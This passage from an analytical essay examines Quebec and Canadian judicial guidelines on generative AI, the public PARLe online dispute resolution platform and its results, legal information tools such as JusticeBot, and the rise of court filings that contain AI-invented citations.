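Quebec's chief justices rule out computer judges. On 31 August 2026, the heads of the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Quebec and the municipal courts signed common guidelines on judges' use of generative AI. According to Thomas Vernier's article for the legal news site Droit-inc, *« Juger est un acte exclusivement humain »* (2026), the guidelines state twice that judging is an exclusively human act. No judge may delegate any part of the decision to such a system, however sophisticated it is.

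The Canadian Judicial Council, which covers federally appointed judges, published the second edition of its own guidelines on 20 October. Vernier (2026) explains in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* that the guidelines sort uses of AI into permitted, limited and prohibited. Judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal are subject to both documents, which do not always match.

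| Use by a judge | Quebec's four courts | Canadian Judicial Council |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the judge's own text | Possible, but not for draft judgments | Permitted |
| Translating draft reasons | Not for draft judgments | Limited: needs independent verification |
| Summarising documents | Possible if strictly descriptive | Permitted if the judge checks the summary |
| Making a chronology | Possible, from facts already identified | Permitted, from undisputed facts |
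| Deciding facts, credibility or the outcome | Advised against, and "must not" in the dividing-line test | Prohibited |

The Council's limited category also includes finding inconsistencies in the evidence and identifying ranges of sentences or damages. Half of Barnett and Ormerod's sentencing tool would therefore be allowed, with verification. The other half, which outlines the sentencing remarks, would go against Quebec's advice not to use AI to draft any part of a judge's analysis. So would the fully drafted judgments that Kramer and colleagues imagine a judge reviewing and approving.

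Quebec's courts also advise judges not to ask AI for outside information or analysis that could influence the decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate it. This is probably the best rule in either document. It would stop a judge from privately consulting a prediction or bias warning of the kind Vermeys has in mind, but the judge could still show it to the parties and invite their comments. In other respects the chief justices are stricter than Vermeys. They say they do not encourage adopting generative AI, while he and his co-authors see clear scope for using it to support judges' decisions.

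Some of the distinctions will be hard to apply. Quebec allows a summary that reports who said what and in what order, but not one that selects what matters. Yet every summary leaves something out. If a program reduces the tenant's forty emails to one page and omits the email in which the landlord promised a heater, it has affected the case even though the summary contains no opinion about it.

The parties may never learn that the judge used an AI summary. The Council says that a judge's individual use of AI generally requires no disclosure, although courts must be open about the systems they deploy. This position has some merit, since judges don't disclose which paragraphs a law clerk drafted. But a party who doesn't know about the summary can't point out what it left out. The safeguard is the judge's own checking, which is the first thing a judge cuts back on when short of time.

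UNESCO's Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals, from December 2025, are much more general and are not binding. They accept AI as an aid to judges but reject it as a substitute for human decision-making. They set out fifteen principles, including information security, auditability and human oversight, and address both the courts that acquire systems and the judges who use them. This makes them closer to the 2023 paper than to the Canadian lists of tasks. A court buying software would find UNESCO's approach more useful, while a judge deciding whether to paste a witness statement into an AI tool would get more help from the Council's, which prohibits putting court documents into tools outside the court's control.

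### Who controls the software?

All these rules assume that judges remain free to disagree with the software. Eltis (2024), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, fears in *Déléguer l'autorité au système ?* that courts will outsource the judicial function, and that judges will lose their agency as they come to defer to private companies' systems. A judge could come to defer without being ordered to if the software is usually right, checking it takes an hour, and thirty other files are waiting.

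*Judge v robot?* adds that companies lead most AI innovation and may have little regard for its wider effects on justice. The Council of Europe counted 176 court technology tools in its resource centre, including 51 added in 2025. Not all of these use AI or come from private suppliers, so the figures show growth in technology but not dependence. The field experiments on risk scores also found less deference than would be expected from Eltis's argument. However, a judge can compare a score with their own impression of a defendant, whereas a fluent draft judgment may leave them with nothing to compare it to.

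The usual reply is that human judges are slow, inconsistent and biased. Robert Buckland, once the minister responsible for the courts of England and Wales, points out in *AI, Judges and Judgement* that the Crown Courts there ended 2022 with more than 60,000 outstanding cases, and that AI judges don't need rest. But the Crown Courts try serious crimes, usually with a jury if the defendant pleads not guilty, and these are among the last cases anyone should give to a machine. Delay is a better argument for automating scheduling, paperwork and perhaps small money claims.

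The point about inconsistency is harder to answer. When asylum judges reach extremely different results in similar cases, applicants can take little comfort in knowing that a human being was responsible. Using one system in every court would remove much of that variation, but it would also repeat any mistake in every courtroom. A hundred judges would at least make different mistakes, and appeal courts could compare their decisions. An appeal court that used the same system might not notice the mistake at all.

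A supplier could correct such a mistake everywhere with a single update, which nobody can do with a hundred judges. But the next update could also change the outcome of thousands of cases without any change in the law. The Council's guidelines address part of this risk by covering how to evaluate a tool before a court deploys it and monitor it afterwards. Courts would also need contracts that let them keep the old version running until they had tested an update, and refuse the update until then.

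## Do these tools make justice easier to reach?

Vermeys has published more on online dispute resolution (ODR) than on machine judges. In *L'émergence et l'évolution des tribunaux virtuels au Canada*, Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas (2020) argue that ODR should be a public service, and their main example is PARLe, a working system. Both have ties to PARLe, since Vermeys helps run the laboratory that built it and Maria-Fernanda Acevedo Lanas was the project's chief registrar.

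### Why a public platform?

Most early private platforms failed, and Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas put much of the blame on incentives and money. Consumers liked ECODIR, a European platform similar to PARLe, but merchants ignored its invitations because they faced no consequences for doing so. The platforms also needed funding. A PARLe case costs about $150 (all amounts are Canadian), for an average claim of about $2,000. If the parties split that cost, people with small claims may not bother. Making the loser pay doesn't work either, since a mediated settlement has no loser. If the merchant pays, the merchant chooses the platform, which then has a reason to keep merchants happy.

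In Quebec, the state pays for PARLe, which the Office de la protection du consommateur, the province's consumer protection agency, launched in November 2016 with the Laboratory and the justice ministry. Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas call the funders neutral. That is a generous description of an agency whose job is to protect consumers, although the mediators are lawyers and notaries from an accredited list.

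Their own evidence suggests that power over merchants matters more than public ownership. eBay's private system handled about 60 million disputes a year, because eBay could expel sellers who did not cooperate. The Office has a milder version of this power. If a merchant refuses to negotiate, the system automatically files a complaint with the Office, which may investigate. A settled dispute does not count as a complaint, so settling helps a business stay off the Office's annual list of the most complained-about companies. No private platform has such power over an ordinary furniture shop, so the case for a public one is strong. But because settled disputes do not count, a shop could sell hundreds of bad fridges, settle with everyone who complains, and never appear on the list.

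### One complaint, step by step

Suppose a $1,400 fridge stops cooling after fourteen months, and the shop refuses to help because its one-year warranty has run out. This invented example illustrates the procedure that Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas describe.

1. The buyer contacts the Office. An agent checks that the complaint suits the platform, that the shop takes part, and that the buyer can use a computer or knows someone who can help. The buyer then receives an access code.
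2. The buyer fills in two short forms, one for the problem ("the goods are defective") and one for the proposed solution, such as a refund. The buyer can attach the invoice, or a recording if the fridge makes a strange noise.
3. The shop receives an email and can accept, make a counter-offer or refuse. The two sides never have to be online at the same time. If they agree, they have a written settlement, which is a contract.
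4. Once each side has made an offer, either can ask for a mediator. Mediation starts automatically if they have no agreement after 20 working days. The mediator sees the earlier offers, talks to the parties together or separately, and can propose a compromise or upload relevant judgments.
5. If mediation fails after 15 working days, with up to two extensions, the process stops. The buyer can then sue, normally in the small claims division of the Court of Quebec.

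Nobody on PARLe decides who is right. Ontario's condominium tribunal uses the same technology but adds a decision stage. PARLe's designers chose forms over free text because many consumers struggle to write a claim and because people are ruder online.

Without extensions, the deadlines allow at most 35 working days, or seven weeks, for the whole process. Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas give no average for how long cases actually take.

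### Does it work?

The published figures come from the people who built or run the platform. The Office de la protection du consommateur's *Rapport annuel de gestion 2024-2025* (2025) counts files and agreements, and its *Sondage de satisfaction auprès des usagers des services de l'Office* (2025) reports a survey of users. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *La facture* (2024) repeats settlement rates that the Office gave to a Radio-Canada programme.

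| Period | Cases | Settled | Satisfaction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From November 2016 (published 2020) | Over 7,800 referred | Over 70% of opened files; 45% without a mediator | 91.7% satisfied, at January 2019 | Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas |
| November 2024 | Not given | 76%; 56% for cars | Not given | Cyberjustice Laboratory |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | About 2,630 | 1,844 agreements, worth $1,005 on average | Not given | Office de la protection du consommateur |
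| Same year, survey | 383 consumers | 71% | 8.2 out of 10 | Office de la protection du consommateur |

These are good results for a free service, but we can't tell from them how many of these people would have settled anyway. The Office also offers an information kit, with a template for a formal demand letter and the relevant articles of law. In the same survey, 66% of people who used the kit said they had resolved their problem at least partly. That is only five points below the figure for PARLe, which has mediators and a platform. The Office rightly warns against this comparison, because appliance and furniture disputes mostly go to PARLe, while people with car or renovation disputes tend to use the kit. PARLe's real effect could therefore be well above five points or close to zero.

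The changing mix of cases also makes it hard to compare settlement rates from year to year. About 40 car dealers took part in the summer of 2024 and nearly 400 by March 2025. Suppose that 56% of car disputes settle and 80% of the others do. Even if merchants remain just as cooperative, the overall rate would fall from 76% to 68% if car disputes grew from a sixth of the cases to half.

The arrival of the dealers was a good opportunity for a proper test. Researchers could compare complaints made in the same months against dealers who joined early and dealers who joined later. Better still, the Office could randomly assign some eligible consumers to start with the kit alone, then check after six months who had been paid and who had gone to court.

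Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas conclude from their satisfaction figure that even people who failed to settle feel they had access to justice and will probably not sue. The 2025 survey gives this some support, since its percentages imply that about half the consumers who reached no agreement still gave a score of 8 or more. But someone who likes the service and then abandons a valid claim has not obtained justice.

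In the abstract of *ODR as a Public Service* (2019), Vermeys and Jean-François Roberge, a law professor who studies dispute resolution, write that PARLe, the Ontario tribunal and British Columbia's online tribunal have all demonstrated that public ODR can increase people's sense of justice. "Demonstrated" seems premature, because the Cyberjustice Laboratory lists a case study led by Roberge, running from 2018 to 2021, to assess whether PARLe could do this.

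### Where AI comes in

None of PARLe's results up to 2020 depended on AI. Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas wanted to add AI to inform the parties. They did not want it to replace the mediator, an idea they group with the "whim" of the robot judge. Someone who wrongly values a loss at $1,000 may take an honest offer of $100 as an insult, but might settle after seeing how courts had treated similar claims. Speech recognition could also help people who have trouble reading or cannot see the screen.

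They are less clear about what the parties should see. They first suggest giving the parties statistics on how often similar claims succeed and how much courts award. A page later they oppose statistical tools, and call it dangerous and useless to tell someone that they have a 75% chance of winning. They argue that the figure means little without the size of the database and the weight of each factor, and that predictions can be self-fulfilling if people drop cases the software predicts they will lose. They would even ban the term "predictive tools" and use "informational tools" instead.

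The concern about bare percentages is fair, but withholding them leaves the fridge buyer at a disadvantage. A shop that deals with hundreds of complaints already knows roughly how they end, while the buyer has no idea. A tool could show that buyers won 15 of 20 similar cases and list those cases. This would give the buyer some of the shop's knowledge without presenting the figure as a certain prediction.

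JusticeBot, a Laboratory project, is close to what they describe. Vermeys is not among its named developers. The Laboratoire de cyberjustice's *LLMediator*, a set of project sheets from 2026, describes it as a legal information assistant that takes people through structured pathways. In the Montreal heating case, the tenant might answer questions about whether the lease includes heating and whether the landlord knew about the problem, then read an explanation of the possible remedies and next steps. The method, which Hannes Westermann and Benyekhlef published in 2023, combines legal rules with references to similar past cases, so a user can see how judges have applied a vague word like "reasonable".

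JusticeBot gives information rather than a ruling because only one party answers its questions. The landlord could answer the same questions differently and get a different result, and nobody would have tested either account. JusticeBot's effect on access to justice is unknown, since the Laboratory's empirical study is still a long-term plan.

MediationAgent, another Laboratory project, goes much further than Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas wanted to in 2020. It is meant to act as an autonomous mediator, talking to each party in turn to seek a deal. The aim for summer 2026 was a prototype working with simulated parties, with a pilot to follow. The parties could still refuse a deal, which makes MediationAgent less worrying than a robot judge, but the designers would have to decide what information the tool may share with one side about the other.

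### More data or more privacy?

Tools that learn from past cases need court decisions, and Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas think Quebec has too few. They cite an estimate by Luc Julia, one of Siri's designers, that training an algorithm properly takes about 100,000 decisions on a single point of law. Quebec's courts issued about 20,000 in 2018 across all subjects. Quebec can't use decisions from places with different laws, and has to discard old ones when its own law changes. Online dispute resolution adds to the shortage because Quebec law makes negotiation and mediation confidential.

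The 100,000 figure now looks far too high. The Strasbourg experiment, whatever its flaws, used 584 cases, and a large language model can work from ten relevant judgments supplied with the question. The confidentiality problem remains, because published decisions are not a fair sample of all disputes.

Publishing more court records would help the software but expose the people in them. Vermeys wrote the chapter on the right to privacy in *eAccess to Justice*, a book on digitising courts that also deals with transparency. Privacy and transparency conflict in the heating case. Only a determined person would find the judgment in a courthouse filing room, but if it is online under the tenant's name, any future landlord can find out in seconds that this tenant sues, and may not care that the tenant was right. Some tenants would then decide not to claim, so publishing more records could reduce access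 to justice.

Courts could partly solve this problem by releasing decisions in bulk without the parties' names and keeping the full files open for inspection. A program that learns from heating cases needs the number of cold days, not the tenant's name. But a rare illness or a small town can identify someone without a name, and a journalist may need names to discover that the same landlord keeps appearing in court.

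### Exclusion and pressure to settle

Online justice clearly disadvantages people who can't use a computer, and PARLe's figures can't show how many there are. The Office's agent asks about computer skills before giving access, so people without those skills or someone to help them never enter the statistics. The Chaire LexUM's *Survey finds British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal improves access to justice* reports that researchers recommended "navigators" to guide users and wanted clinic and pro bono lawyers to be able to represent them.

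The best reply is that courthouses exclude people too. Many PARLe users told the Laboratory that their working hours would have kept them out of court. Since January 2019, consumers have also been able to appoint someone to help them or act for them. The reply is convincing as long as in-person service remains available, but much less so if a government treats the platform's success as a reason to end it.

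People without lawyers may also settle for too little. In Canadian Lawyer's *Resolving disputes online*, a lawyer named Chang worries that condominium owners using the British Columbia tribunal could sign agreements that "just don't make any sense". Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas unintentionally illustrate the risk with an example in which a consumer asks for $100, the merchant offers $50, and the mediator proposes $75. If the law entitles the consumer to $100, accepting the compromise means losing $25. The fridge buyer could be in this position, because Quebec law requires goods to last a reasonable time regardless of the shop's own warranty.

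Still, $75 within seven weeks may be better than $100 after a year, especially since small claims fees started at $103 when they wrote. The mediator also has legal training and can show the parties the case law. People who don't know their rights can't tell what they gave up, so satisfaction scores can't show whether they settled for too little. The Office could ask independent lawyers to read a sample of settled files, with the outcomes hidden, and estimate what a judge would have awarded.

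### More work for the courts

Many people without lawyers now use a general chatbot instead of a tool like JusticeBot. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Quebec Superior Court, said in an August 2026 interview that their filings have become clearer and better organised, which she considers a real benefit for them and for judges (Vernier, 2026, *L'IA et les tribunaux*). But she said the filings are also longer, more of them cite irrelevant or non-existent judgments, and some look polished but have no substance. Since a fabricated citation looks legitimate, judges and their researchers may have to check every authority in a document.

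*Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Vernier, 2026) reports that, by 4 November, the Courtready database had recorded 284 Canadian decisions that noted faulty use of AI, 37 of them in Quebec. In 230 of the 284, someone had cited decisions that did not exist. The database has 8 decisions from 2024, 104 from 2025 and 146 from the first nine months of 2026. About 83% of the decisions reviewed involved people representing themselves. Of the 37 Quebec decisions, 11 led to a severe sanction, 14 to a warning and 12 to no recorded sanction.

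These numbers are small next to the 20,000 decisions that Quebec's courts issued in 2018 alone. But they include only the cases where a judge noticed the problem and wrote about it, and Courtready's co-founder, Tom Macintosh Zheng, thinks they are probably a small fraction of the total. The count also leaves out the time judges spend checking citations that turn out to be real.

Without AI, these litigants would still have no lawyers, and the confused filings that Paquette remembers would probably return. Invented citations are also among the easier AI errors to catch. A court could require a working link to every judgment cited, and the registry's software could reject a filing with a dead link before a judge saw it. Public tools could prevent many of these errors if they drew on a fixed set of reliable legal sources, as the Superior Court's pilot chatbots for judges do, according to the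 Comité d'action's *Répertoire d'initiatives liées à l'intelligence artificielle (l'IA) dans les tribunaux judiciaires*. Someone would still have to read the judgments cited, because neither measure would catch a real judgment that doesn't support the argument.
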